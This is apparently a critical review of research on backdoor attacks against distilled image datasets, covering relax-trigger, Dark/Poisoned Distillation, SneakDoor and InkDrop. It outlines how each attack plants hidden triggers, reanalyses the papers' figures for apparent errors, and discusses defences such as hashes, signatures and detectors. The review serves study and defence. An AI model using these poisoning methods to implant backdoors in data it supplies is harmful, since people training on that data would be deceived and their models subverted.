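With 100 images, relax-trigger lost more than half of its effect and did much worse than an unoptimized 16×16 white square. With 500 images, it did slightly better than the square. The ResNet's clean accuracy with relax-trigger also rose, from 26.3% with 100 images to 34.0% with 500, so the ResNet seems to have learned both the ordinary task and the backdoor better from the larger set.

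On traffic signs, the ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.4% as the distilled set grew from 430 to 2,150 images, but relax-trigger's success rate fell from 69.1% to 65.3%. The 16×16 white square had higher success rates in both settings, at 84.2% and 70.1%. When the downstream model changes, the trigger designed to lower all three terms has no consistent advantage over a large white patch, although the patch covers a quarter of the picture.

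### The reported accuracy of 96%

Chung and colleagues report much better transfer to a small three-layer ConvNet. With 500 distilled CIFAR-10 images, they report a clean accuracy of 95.96% and a success rate of 100% for simple-trigger, and 93.13% and 82.8% for relax-trigger.

These accuracies are not credible as results on ordinary test photographs, because they would mean that a small distilled set trains a small network far better than the full dataset does. In the same paper, a three-layer ConvNet trained on the full poisoned dataset reached only 70.0%. With the 500 distilled images, the kernel model reached about 44% and the ResNet about 34%.

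The mistake was probably to measure accuracy on too few test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an average over several runs could take almost any value to two decimal places. But all four accuracies for the 500-image sets, two for the ConvNet and two for a fully connected network, are multiples of 1/495. Five runs on 99 test images would produce such values. For example, 95.96% is 475 correct out of 495. Allowing for rounding, the four accuracies for the 100-image sets are all multiples of 1/95, which corresponds to five runs on 19 images.

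Both of these apparent test sets are one image short of a fifth of the distilled set. Chung and colleagues most likely held back about a fifth of the synthetic images and tested the networks on those. Recognizing synthetic images after training on others from the same set may be easy, and it does not measure accuracy on photographs. Chung and colleagues state that in another experiment in the same appendix, a search for good network architectures, they evaluated models on the dataset used to train them.

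The success rates from the ConvNet experiment may have the same flaw, so they are weak evidence that the backdoor transfers. Chung and colleagues conclude from this experiment that using more images per class may reduce the problems caused by changing models. Their ResNet results support that conclusion for CIFAR-10 but not for traffic signs.

### Other distillation methods

The triggers can also work when the attacker distils the poisoned source data with a method other than KIP. Chung and colleagues tested two other methods on CIFAR-10. With FRePo, which performs regression on a neural network's features, simple-trigger had a success rate of 83.1% at ten images per class, and relax-trigger had 81.6% at fifty. With distribution matching and a fully connected network, simple-trigger and relax-trigger had rates of 77.0% and 76.0% at ten images per class, and 76.8% and 76.2% at fifty.

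Both triggers therefore still worked when the distillation method changed, but relax-trigger no longer outperformed simple-trigger. The version of simple-trigger in these tests was probably the faint white overlay, because an opaque one would have scored 0% or 100% in any single run. If so, the optimization that added 24 points with KIP added nothing with distribution matching. One would expect this if the pattern mainly exploited the kernel it was optimized for.

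Relax-trigger did much better when Yang and colleagues reran it in *SNEAKDOOR*, using fifty images per class and distilling with a ConvNet. The table gives its attack success rates on four of their datasets.

| Source data | Distribution matching | Gradient matching | IDM | DataDAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 1.000 |
| STL10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
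| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.941 | 0.973 |

Here the optimized pattern did much better than simple-trigger in the same reruns. Simple-trigger scored 0.590 on CIFAR-10 with distribution matching. Five runs with an opaque overlay could not all have scored close to that, so the trigger was again a faint one. The two papers disagree about relax-trigger, perhaps partly because they used different downstream networks for distribution matching.

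Relax-trigger sometimes reduced clean accuracy. NaiveAttack left almost no backdoor in the same reruns, so its clean accuracy is a reasonable substitute for that of an untampered set. With distribution matching on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 0.632 for NaiveAttack and 0.574 for relax-trigger, a drop of almost six points that a recipient might notice. With IDM on CIFAR-10, relax-trigger didn't reduce accuracy but worked only about half the time. DoorPing and simple-trigger did even worse in that setting, so something about IDM seems to suppress fixed triggers on this dataset.

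The network used for distillation also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced the ConvNet with a version of AlexNet, relax-trigger reached a success rate of 0.95 in only six of twenty combinations of dataset and method. Five of the other fourteen used gradient matching, which produced such poor distilled sets that clean accuracy was below 0.26. The remaining nine had success rates between 0.636 and 0.872. Relax-trigger may have done worse with AlexNet because its pattern is optimized for the kernel of a small three-layer network, which may resemble a ConvNet more than it resembles AlexNet.

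## Backdoors added to a finished distilled set without the source data

Unlike the successful attacks described so far, the one in *Dark Distillation*, by Yang, Yan and colleagues, does not need the source data. The attacker intercepts a clean distilled set and alters it without knowing how the owner made it or what network the users will train. The results below come from the later version of the paper, *Poisoned Distillation*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

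These attacks are difficult because the trigger must work on real photographs, but the attacker has only a few synthetic images, which may look nothing like photographs. When Liu and colleagues stamped a patch on one of 100 finished images, the attack barely worked, so the attacker has to change the images less directly.

### Reconstructing substitutes for the photographs

The attacker first trains a network on the intercepted set. The network learns something about real ships and trucks because the distilled images contain that information.

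Next, the attacker uses the network to make substitutes for the missing photographs. Starting from random noise x, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower

L_re = −log p_c(x)

where p_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. If the network gives the noise a 10% chance of being a ship, the loss is 2.3. When the probability reaches 90%, the loss is 0.1. Yang, Yan and colleagues make five such images per class and call them conceptual archetypes. The archetypes need not look like ships to a person, as long as the network's internal features for them resemble those for real ships.

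The evidence for this resemblance is a two-dimensional plot of the features of archetypes and real MNIST digits, in which both kinds of image fall into the same clusters. This is weak support because MNIST is the easiest of the paper's datasets, and a network that confidently classifies an image as a "3" will tend to place it near other 3s whatever it looks like.

The archetypes may not need to be very realistic. The trigger is an opaque square in the bottom right corner, so its pixels are identical on an archetype and on a photograph. The network only has to learn to respond to the square, whatever surrounds it. Using plain noise or the distilled images as backgrounds instead would show whether the archetypes help, but the main experiments vary only the number of archetypes.

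### The combined loss

In the third step, the attacker stamps the square on the archetypes and adjusts the distilled images to lower a loss with two parts:

L = α·L_backdoor + (1 − α)·L_path

L_backdoor is the network's error on the stamped archetypes when the target class is treated as the correct answer for all of them. L_path grows with the squared difference between the gradients that the original and altered images produce in the network. This is gradient matching with the original distilled set in place of the source data. It is meant to keep a network trained on the altered images close to the path it would have followed on the originals, so that clean accuracy does not fall much.

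The printed equations don't show how L_backdoor affects the images. L_backdoor depends on the stamped archetypes and the network's weights, but the attacker updates those weights on the original distilled set, so changing a pixel in the altered set would not change L_backdoor. It would change only L_path, which is lowest when the attacker changes nothing.

Since the attack does work, the actual procedure presumably measures L_backdoor after the network has taken a training step on the altered images. For a small step, the ideal altered images would then produce the gradient

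g = g_original + c·g_backdoor

where g_original is the gradient from the honest images and g_backdoor is the gradient from the stamped archetypes. The number c grows with α. Each training step would teach the original task and push the network slightly towards the backdoor. This fits the reported effect of α: raising it kept the success rate high but reduced clean accuracy. Yang, Yan and colleagues recommend 0.5.

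### Success rates and accuracy

The experiments cover five source datasets and four distillation methods: gradient matching, distribution matching, trajectory matching, and DSA, a version of gradient matching that also applies random changes such as crops to the images. The attacker uses a ConvNet. The table shows selected results for users who also train a ConvNet, for 100 epochs (passes through the distilled set). All results are percentages averaged over ten random seeds.

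| Source data | Distillation method | Images per class | Accuracy, honest set | Accuracy, altered set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 1 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 10 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | DSA | 10 | 44.2 | 34.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trajectory matching | 10 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution matching | 50 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 99.3 |
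| CIFAR-100 | DSA | 10 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 41.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient matching | 50 | 79.4 | 69.5 | 99.5 |
| MNIST | Gradient matching | 50 | 97.7 | 89.3 | 100 |
| SVHN | Gradient matching | 1 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 100 |

On every dataset except CIFAR-100, the success rate with this network was always above 99%. The attacker does not optimize the square to fool networks, so a small one should have little effect on a clean model. However, the main paper does not give the square's size or colour, and patch size made a very large difference in some of Liu and colleagues' experiments.

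Yang, Yan and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as acceptable. That is fair for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with gradient matching and one image per class, where accuracy fell by one or two points, but hard to accept for the distribution-matching set, where it fell by 19. After the attack, a model trained on that set's 500 images was worse than one trained on 100 untouched images from gradient matching. On CIFAR-100 with DSA, accuracy fell by almost two thirds, and the backdoor still failed more than half the time.

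The attack lowered accuracy on the four larger CIFAR-10 sets from 42.6–54.2% to 34.8–37.8%, which seems to erase much of the advantage of the better distillation methods. One possible reason is that it matches gradients only over the ten epochs that the attacker's network trains on the honest set. On CIFAR-10 with gradient matching and ten images per class, accuracy was 0.8 points lower with the altered set after the user's first ten epochs, but 6.7 points lower after 100. MNIST doesn't fit this explanation, since with fifty images per class the gap shrank from 13.9 to 8.4 points.

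A drop of 10 or 20 points would probably alert any user who has real test images and knows what accuracy to expect.

### Other networks

The backdoor often carried over to networks that the attacker had not used. The best evidence comes from Fashion-MNIST, where DSA with ten images per class gave an attack success rate of 100% on both VGG11 and the deeper ResNet34. These networks classified 69.9% and 62.2% of ordinary images correctly. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where gradient matching with ten images per class gave a success rate of 88.0% on ResNet18, but the network classified only 14.3% of ordinary images correctly, not far above random guessing. Even when trained on the set without the backdoor, it classified only 18.5% correctly.

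Longer training sometimes weakened the backdoor. On CIFAR-100 with DSA and ten images per class, the attack's success rate on VGG11 fell from 96.2% after 50 epochs to 60.2% after 100, while the network's clean accuracy rose slightly. The other VGG network and both ResNets showed the same pattern.

The attacker's choice of network matters much more than Yang, Yan and colleagues suggest. They replaced the ConvNet with three other networks on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, and conclude that the attack remains highly effective. Depending on the distillation method, the success rates were 18% to 23% with AlexNet, 50% to 77% with VGG11 and 18% to 74% with VGG16, and they varied greatly between seeds. The ConvNet may work best because the owners' sets were probably distilled with one, which would also explain its much higher accuracy on the clean sets. If so, an attacker who knows nothing about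 the distillation still benefits from guessing the usual network.

The accuracy comparison for VGG11 also contains an apparent copying error. For gradient matching, it lists 25.66% accuracy on the honest set, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure for one image per class and 35.27% for ten. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points rather than two.

### The attack in under a minute

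The abstract of *Poisoned Distillation* states that the attacker can inject the backdoor within one minute. The 2025 abstract more accurately limited this claim to certain cases. The measurement used CIFAR-10 distilled by gradient matching to one image per class, ten images in total. Making 50 archetypes at 0.53 seconds each took 26.5 seconds, and ten epochs of altering the images took another 15, for a total of 41.5 seconds on one graphics card. This total excludes the time to train the first network on the intercepted set.

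At the same speed, a larger task such as CIFAR-100, with 500 archetypes, would take more than four minutes. Speed matters only if the attacker has to alter a file while a user waits for it, because an attacker who replaces a file on a server can prepare the new version in advance.

The main paper includes no tests of detectors or repairs, and Yang, Yan and colleagues leave defences to future research.

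### Is interception more realistic than a dishonest provider?

Yang, Yan and colleagues doubt that owners would sabotage their own data. They also call earlier threat models unrealistic because owners usually protect both the source data and the distillation method from outsiders. That protection doesn't stop a dishonest provider, who already has access to both.

Not all later papers adopt the interception threat. *InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites *Dark Distillation* but still assumes a malicious provider with the full source data. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), the attacker publishes a distilled set on an open platform and waits for someone to use it. This route is even simpler because the attacker doesn't need to intercept anything or find a customer for a distillation service. The attack makes the victim's model perform a hidden second task instead of responding to a trigger,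 but a backdoor could spread in the same way.

An attacker who intercepts a distilled set benefits from the honest provider's reputation. Users already want that set, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to choose it, as a stranger uploading their own would.

The lack of source data may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026), which examines how distilled sets leak private information, assumes that owners release them on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face and that an attacker can collect similar public data. An attacker who intercepts a distilled set of ships and trucks can download photographs of both, and would not need archetypes. The restriction matters more for private data such as medical scans, but these experiments use only public datasets of digits, clothes and everyday objects.

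The interceptor must control the copy that users receive. They could do this by tampering with a download, breaking into the server that hosts the file, or persuading users to download an altered copy from somewhere else. Yang, Yan and colleagues add that people may store distilled sets on many small devices, which gives an attacker more places to break in. The attacker must also be able to put the trigger on the model's inputs later, as in any backdoor attack.

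### Checksums and signatures

An honest provider can make interception much harder with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, and finding an altered file with the same fingerprint is infeasible with a modern hash function such as SHA-256. Users can check the fingerprint without knowing anything about backdoors.

Hash checks suit distilled sets well because the sets are small, fixed files. Large collections of web images are harder to protect this way. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that, of 3.3 million images in one such collection, 2.9 million were still online several years later but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the mismatched images had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing, but a strict check would reject them all.

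A hash is little use if it is stored with the file on a server that the attacker controls, because the attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this as long as the provider's private key is safe and users know which public key to trust. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes a signed record that contains hashes of a dataset and its labels. The user's software checks the signature and the hashes before training.

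These checks help only if people use them. According to Stokes and colleagues, training data rarely came with more than a hash posted on a website and made with MD5, an older function. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that only two of the web-image datasets it examined had hashes, both of them collections of faces. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked the hashes. Interception is therefore a realistic threat to careless users, even though the remedy takes little effort and is well understood.

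Neither hashing nor signing stops a dishonest provider, who can do both to a backdoored set as easily as to a clean one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) makes the general point that hashes can show which data someone used for training, but not whether the data were manipulated. The same problem arises if an interceptor republishes an altered set under a new name with a new signature, which will be valid.

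A public log of hashes would at least make it hard for a provider to give one customer a different file from everyone else, and it would preserve evidence if someone later found a backdoor. Yang and colleagues go further in *SNEAKDOOR* and recommend strict tracking of how providers generate their datasets. With a complete record of the source data, software and random seeds, an auditor could repeat the distillation and compare the results. But the auditor would need the source data, which the provider may have distilled to avoid sharing, and would have to repeat the computation that the customer wanted to avoid. Repeating the distillation would also reproduce any backdoor already in the source data.

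## What it means for the attack to be invisible

A valid signature does not rule out a dishonest provider, so a careful recipient may want to inspect the distilled images and, later, the inputs to the finished model. Most of the triggers described so far would be obvious in those inputs, because they are white squares or overlays that make the whole picture paler. Two overlapping groups of researchers designed SneakDoor and InkDrop, both posted in March 2026, to escape notice in both the distilled images and the inputs.

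### Three kinds of invisibility

"Invisible" can mean three things: that the distilled images look like those from a distillation without a backdoor, that an input containing the trigger looks like an ordinary photograph, and that statistical tests detect nothing unusual in either. Yang and colleagues include all three in their definition of stealth, but each can be true without the others.

If an honest distilled set looks like television static, nobody would notice a few more altered pixels in it, but the trigger could still be a white square that anyone would spot on a photograph. SneakDoor may have the opposite problem. Its trigger can be too faint to see on a photograph, but the attacker also relabels whole images. If the attack makes a model classify cats as dogs, about a third of the images used to distill the "dog" class are really cats, and the distilled dogs may look more like cats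 than they should. A recipient with an honest set for comparison might notice, but few will have one.

Statistical tests and human eyes detect different things. If an attacker alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by two grey levels out of 255, nobody will see the checkerboard. But a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, represents the whole checkerboard as a single number, which may stand out because photographs contain little detail that fine. For this reason, *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) assesses the visible image and its frequencies separately. Conversely, a visible square in one of a class's fifty distilled images barely changes the class average, so a test that compares averages could miss it.

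### How SneakDoor and InkDrop work

Both attacks assume a dishonest provider with all the source data and follow the same steps. The attacker trains a stand-in for the recipient's model and looks for a source class that the stand-in tends to confuse with the target class. The attacker then trains a second network, the generator, to compute a small perturbation for each source image that pushes the stand-in's prediction towards the target class. Finally, the attacker relabels some of the perturbed images, mixes them with real images of the target class and distils the mixture. The other classes come from clean data.

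Starting with classes that models already confuse makes a fainter trigger possible, because many of the source images need only a small change to be classified as the target. On CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, Yang and colleagues compared SneakDoor's chosen pair of classes with an arbitrary pair. The arbitrary pair needed a much more visible perturbation and lowered clean accuracy from 0.626 to 0.591. Their figures show that the attack success rate rose slightly, from 0.989 to 0.995, although they write that it fell slightly.

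SneakDoor selects the source and target together, as the pair with the highest rate of confusion. This limits the harm an attacker can choose to do. A model's most common mistake may be to call a cat a dog, while the attacker wants it to read a stop sign as a speed limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well for such specific goals. The triggered image is

x' = x + α·G(x), with every value of G(x) between −ε and ε

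where G is the generator and α and ε are fixed numbers. No pixel can change by more than α·ε.

In InkDrop, the attacker chooses the target class, then picks the source class by scoring each candidate on how often the stand-in mistakes its images for the target and how closely the stand-in's predicted probabilities for them resemble those for real target images. The attacker keeps only the source images to which the stand-in already assigns the highest target-class probability. InkDrop also trains its stand-in on the full source data, whereas SneakDoor uses a clean distilled set.

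InkDrop has no fixed limit on the perturbation. Its generator minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ₁·L_contrast + λ₂·L_soft + λ₃·L_L2 + λ₄·L_LPIPS

L_contrast pulls the features of the triggered image towards those of real target images and away from those of clean source images. L_soft does something similar for the predicted probabilities. L_L2 penalizes large pixel changes. L_LPIPS penalizes changes in what a separate, pre-trained network detects in the image, such as edges and textures, on the theory that these changes match human perception more closely than pixel differences do.

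*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) had already described an attack that uses a different trigger for every image. It also reports a test in which the trigger generated for one image is applied to another. On ImageNet, this sharply reduced the attack's success rate. SneakDoor and InkDrop have not been tested this way, so their generators might be producing nearly the same pattern for every image.

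### Success rates, accuracy and transfer

The table gives results for sets with fifty images per class, with a ConvNet as both the distillation model and the downstream model. The cells for the two attacks show the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy. The last column shows accuracy under NaiveAttack, which again stands in for a clean set.

| Source data | Distillation method | SneakDoor | InkDrop | Accuracy, NaiveAttack |
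|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution matching | 0.989 / 0.626 | 0.997 / 0.622 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 | IDM | 0.975 / 0.643 | 1.000 / 0.647 | 0.652 |
| STL10 | Distribution matching | 0.973 / 0.598 | 1.000 / 0.581 | 0.621 |
| STL10 | IDM | 0.979 / 0.658 | 0.933 / 0.648 | 0.667 |
| SVHN | Distribution matching | 1.000 / 0.800 | 0.998 / 0.775 | 0.799 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IDM | 1.000 / 0.877 | 0.986 / 0.842 | 0.887 |

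SneakDoor lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in the full results, and InkDrop by at most 4.5. Few recipients would notice losses that small. SneakDoor also worked on larger images. On ImageNette, a ten-class dataset with 224×224 images, its success rate was 0.981 with distribution matching and 0.943 with DataDAM.

SneakDoor usually transferred to other architectures, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues distilled three datasets with a ConvNet and trained three other networks on the results. With distillation methods other than gradient matching, the attack success rate was at least 0.9 in 21 of 27 cases, and the lowest was 0.539. With gradient matching, it reached 0.9 in only one of nine cases. They attribute this to the poor quality of gradient-matching sets, which may be right, but one failure is hard to explain that way. An AlexNet trained on the CIFAR-10 set classified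 42.6% of ordinary images correctly but had an attack success rate of zero, even though the attacker had picked two classes that models tend to confuse.

In all 36 cases where Yang and colleagues distilled with a ConvNet and trained a different network, InkDrop's success rate was 1.000. On STL10 with IDM, the rate was higher for all three networks not used for distillation than for the ConvNet itself.

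Comparisons with older attacks need some care. The SneakDoor and InkDrop papers share most of their baseline runs, but for DoorPing on Tiny-ImageNet with IDM, SneakDoor reports a success rate of 0.089 and InkDrop reports 1.000, both with an accuracy of 0.512.

### Which images count towards the success rate

SneakDoor's success rate almost certainly counts only test images from the source class. Yang and colleagues do not specify this, but the rates in their defence experiments are all multiples of 1/1,000 on CIFAR-10, 1/800 on STL10 and 1/50 on Tiny-ImageNet, to within rounding. Each class has 1,000 test images in CIFAR-10, 800 in STL10 and 50 in Tiny-ImageNet.

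Testing one class is reasonable for a trigger designed for one class, but it makes the comparison with other attacks uneven. On the ten-class datasets, the older triggers mostly score around 0.10 when they fail, as expected from a test on images of every class. SneakDoor only has to change the model's prediction for images from the class most easily mistaken for the target, while DoorPing and relax-trigger apparently have to change it for images from every class.

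InkDrop's figures raise a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues define the success rate over triggered test inputs, but the reported rates fit groups of 30 images on STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, 300 on CIFAR-10 and 360 on Fashion-MNIST. For example, 0.9333 is 28 out of 30, and 0.9972 is 359 out of 360. Each group size is exactly 6% of the *training* images in one class, which has 500 images in STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in Fashion-MNIST.

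The success rates reported in InkDrop were most likely measured on the pool of images that the attacker selected because the stand-in model already rated them most similar to the target. If so, the rates come from the easiest images in the easiest class, and some triggered copies of those images were used in the distillation. A real attacker needs the trigger to work on new images, and the InkDrop results may provide very little evidence about whether it would.

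### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes an untampered model misclassify it. The triggers in SneakDoor and InkDrop are very similar to adversarial perturbations, because the generators that produce them learn to fool a stand-in model trained on clean data. SneakDoor's attacker keeps training the generator until the stand-in consistently gives the wrong answer, which happens before the distilled set contains any backdoor.

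If the same perturbation also fools a recipient's model trained on a clean set, the attacker could leave the distilled images unaltered. No person or test could then find a backdoor in the images, because they would not contain one.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes neutral triggers, such as a small corner patch, which have no effect on a clean model, from positive triggers, which already move the input towards the target class. Poisoning the training data strengthens the effect of a positive trigger. In tests on ordinary training sets, small perturbations fooled clean classifiers 41% to 76% of the time and poisoned ones 82% to 97% of the time. Poisoning increased the success rate, but the second range alone would overstate how much.

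Neither paper on distilled sets includes this control. The control would also have to count the source images that a clean model assigns to the target class without a trigger, since the attacker picks a source class whose images are prone to that mistake.

The closest substitute is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues varied SneakDoor's poisoning ratio on STL10. They express the ratio relative to the number of real images in the target class, so their usual value of 0.5 adds one triggered image for every two real ones. Triggered images then make up a third of the class and almost 5% of the whole dataset. A value of 0.1 comes to about 1% of the dataset, the usual ratio in other backdoor research.

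| Triggered images per real target image | Distribution matching | Gradient matching | IDM | DataDAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.881 | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.507 |
| 0.25 | 0.897 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
| 0.50 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.992 |

With DataDAM, the extra poisoned images nearly doubled the success rate while the reported strength of the perturbation hardly changed, so much of the effect must come from the distilled set. With distribution matching, five times as many poisoned images added only nine points to the success rate. That rate might fall steeply as poisoning drops from 0.10 to zero, or it might stay high even with no poisoning. The results don't include a row for zero, which would have shown which is true.

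The AlexNet with a success rate of zero is evidence on the other side, since it shows that the perturbation alone does not fool every network. SneakDoor is therefore probably part backdoor and part adversarial perturbation, in proportions that vary with the distillation method. InkDrop's perfect transfer to every architecture could come from a strong backdoor or from a perturbation that fools nearly any network, and nothing in the paper shows which.

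### What the visibility scores measure

Both papers evaluate the triggered images with PSNR and SSIM, as Xia, Yue and colleagues did in *WaveAttack*. Neither reports these scores for the distilled images.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much the pixel values change. *3S-Attack* (2025) gives the standard formula:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and the triggered image. MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for an 8-bit image or 1 for pixels rescaled to between 0 and 1. The result is in decibels (dB), and every additional 20 dB means a change one tenth the size. A typical change of 14 grey levels gives about 25 dB.

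SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness and structure:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is an image's average brightness and σ² is the variance of its brightness. σₓᵧ is the covariance between images x and y, which is high when the images get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Programs usually calculate SSIM in small windows and average the results.

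For SneakDoor on CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, Yang and colleagues report a PSNR of 73.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.66, but ordinary 8-bit images can't have both. A PSNR of 73.2 dB corresponds to an MSE of 0.0031, which is equivalent to changing about one pixel value in 320 by a single grey level. With so little change, the SSIM would be almost exactly 1.

The PSNR calculation probably mistakenly set MAX to 255 for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which adds 48.1 dB to every score. The corrected PSNR is about 25 dB, which makes an SSIM of 0.66 plausible. In a low-contrast part of a picture, where pixel values vary by about 0.05, unrelated noise of the same size lowers the SSIM to roughly 0.7.

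Other numbers in the paper support this explanation. Simple-trigger, apparently a white overlay that makes the whole picture paler, has a reported PSNR of 61 dB on CIFAR-10. That would mean a typical change of a quarter of a grey level, which nobody could see. In an STL10 experiment with the tightest limit on SneakDoor's perturbation, no pixel could change by more than 0.025, assuming the listed value of α. The reported 82.1 dB would mean a typical change about 300 times smaller than this limit, although nothing else in the generator's objective favors small changes. The corrected score gives a typical change of 0.020, just below the limit.

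The explanation does not fit every result. In four of the twelve settings in that experiment, the corrected change slightly exceeds the limit, and on Fashion-MNIST it far exceeds it. Yang and colleagues may have used other settings there or scaled the pixels differently.

| Trigger | Source data | Reported PSNR | PSNR without the extra 48.1 dB | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakDoor | CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 25.1 | 0.66 |
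| Simple-trigger | CIFAR-10 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 0.69 |
| DoorPing | CIFAR-10 | 59.9 | 11.7 | 0.08 |
| SneakDoor | Fashion-MNIST | 58.4 | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| InkDrop | STL10 | 65.0 | 16.8 | 0.13 |

The mistake raises every PSNR by the same amount, so the ranking does not change and SneakDoor's perturbation is still the faintest on CIFAR-10. But the inflated values make its trigger look far fainter than triggers in other papers. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) reports 24.1 dB on CIFAR-10 for a trigger with an SSIM of 0.90. SneakDoor changes the pixels by about as much and disturbs the local structure more.

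InkDrop's scores are hard to reconcile with the word "invisible" in its title. If the same correction applies, the typical change is about 37 grey levels out of 255, which most people would see at once. Even without the correction, an SSIM of 0.13 means little of the original structure remains. Yet Yang and colleagues describe their example photographs as almost unchanged, so either the examples are unrepresentative or the scores are wrong. Adding the LPIPS loss raised the SSIM only from 0.10 to 0.13. Yang and colleagues do not report LPIPS as a score, although *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) does.

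A high SSIM does not guarantee invisibility either. In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, an obvious square in the corner has an SSIM close to 1 because most of the picture is untouched. The SneakDoor paper reports an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.18 for NaiveAttack's patch on CIFAR-10. A small corner patch cannot produce such a low score, so either the patch was much larger than the original one or the program was not comparing each image with its own triggered copy.

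Both papers also use a version of the Inception Score, which depends on how confidently a network recognizes the images. They treat a low score as a sign of stealth because the images are less recognizable. This seems backwards, since a photograph that has become hard to recognize is more suspicious. The reported values are around 0.0001 or less, but the standard score cannot fall below 1, so they must come from a different calculation.

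Asking people is the direct way to find out whether they notice a trigger. *On the Stealthiness of Attacks against Deep Learning Systems* (2022) combines numerical scores with a user study. The SneakDoor and InkDrop papers report no test with human viewers.

### SneakDoor's bound on the change in the distilled set

For the distilled images, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in place of a score. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of two sets of images. If S_clean and S_poison are the honest and poisoned distilled images of the target class, then

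MMD(S_clean, S_poison) ≤ L_f² · ρ · (L_f·α·ε + δ) / (λ·μ_R)

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the target class and α·ε is the largest change to any pixel. The theorem assumes that features change by at most L_f times the largest pixel change, that the features of each class form a smooth surface, and that every source image lies within a distance δ of some target image. It also assumes that the distillation includes a penalty term with weight λ whose curvature is at least μ_R, which keeps the solution from moving far when the data change a little.

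Even if the theorem is correct, a faint trigger does not make the bound small. δ remains even when ε is zero, because the attacker is still putting cat images in the dog class.

The proof also wrongly uses the distance from each triggered image to the nearest clean image as an upper limit on the distance between the two groups' averages. Suppose the target class's clean images have feature values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the triggered images all have the value 0. Every triggered image then has the same value as a clean one, so the nearest distance is zero, and by the proof's reasoning adding triggered images should not move the class average. But the averages are 5 and 0, so mixing the two groups equally moves the class average from 5 to 2.5.

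The penalty term is another difficulty because the standard distribution-matching objective, as Yang and colleagues write it earlier in the paper, does not include one. Their list of distillation settings gives no value for its weight, λ, and the bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero. They also do not estimate L_f, δ or μ_R, so readers cannot tell whether the bound is small in any of their experiments.

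Even a correct and small bound would not prevent detection, because it would cover only the average of one set of features, and a detector can use other features or look at individual images. The two sets also can't be too similar, because the recipient's model learns the backdoor only from the distilled set. The poisoned images must differ from honest ones enough to change how that model behaves. If they don't, any success the trigger has comes from its ability to fool clean models.

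## Searching the distilled images for signs of a backdoor

A recipient can look at all 100 images of a small distilled set in a few minutes, which nobody could do with 50,000 photographs. Liu and colleagues consider this inspection inevitable, so they want a trigger that a human moderator would miss. Software can also search the images, but existing detectors were built for large collections of photographs, and some of their assumptions don't hold for a distilled set.

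### Inspection by people

A white square on a photograph of a truck stands out because viewers know what trucks look like, but they don't know what a noise-like distilled image should look like.

Liu and colleagues write that DoorPing's trigger is "totally unrecognizable to human inspection". Their evidence is two pairs of CIFAR-10 image grids, each showing a clean distilled set beside a backdoored one. In *InkDrop*, Yang and colleagues disagree, writing that the synthetic images from the earlier attacks often contain unnatural patterns that expose the trigger. Their evidence is also a figure with examples. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers. Such a test would be easy to run by showing people a mixture of clean and backdoored sets, one at a time, and checking whether they identify the backdoored ones more often than chance.

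Recipients without a clean set for reference can still compare the classes in the set they received. DoorPing always puts its patch in the same corner, so the ten airplane images might share a tint there that the other ninety images lack. Averaging the ten would make a shared tint easier to see, because it would reduce unrelated noise to about a third and leave the tint unchanged. Liu and colleagues do not report trying this.

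### How the detectors work

For four of the detectors that researchers have tried on distilled sets, the defender first trains a network on the suspect images and records each image's features, usually the activations in the penultimate layer. The detector then looks within each class for a group of images whose features differ from the rest.

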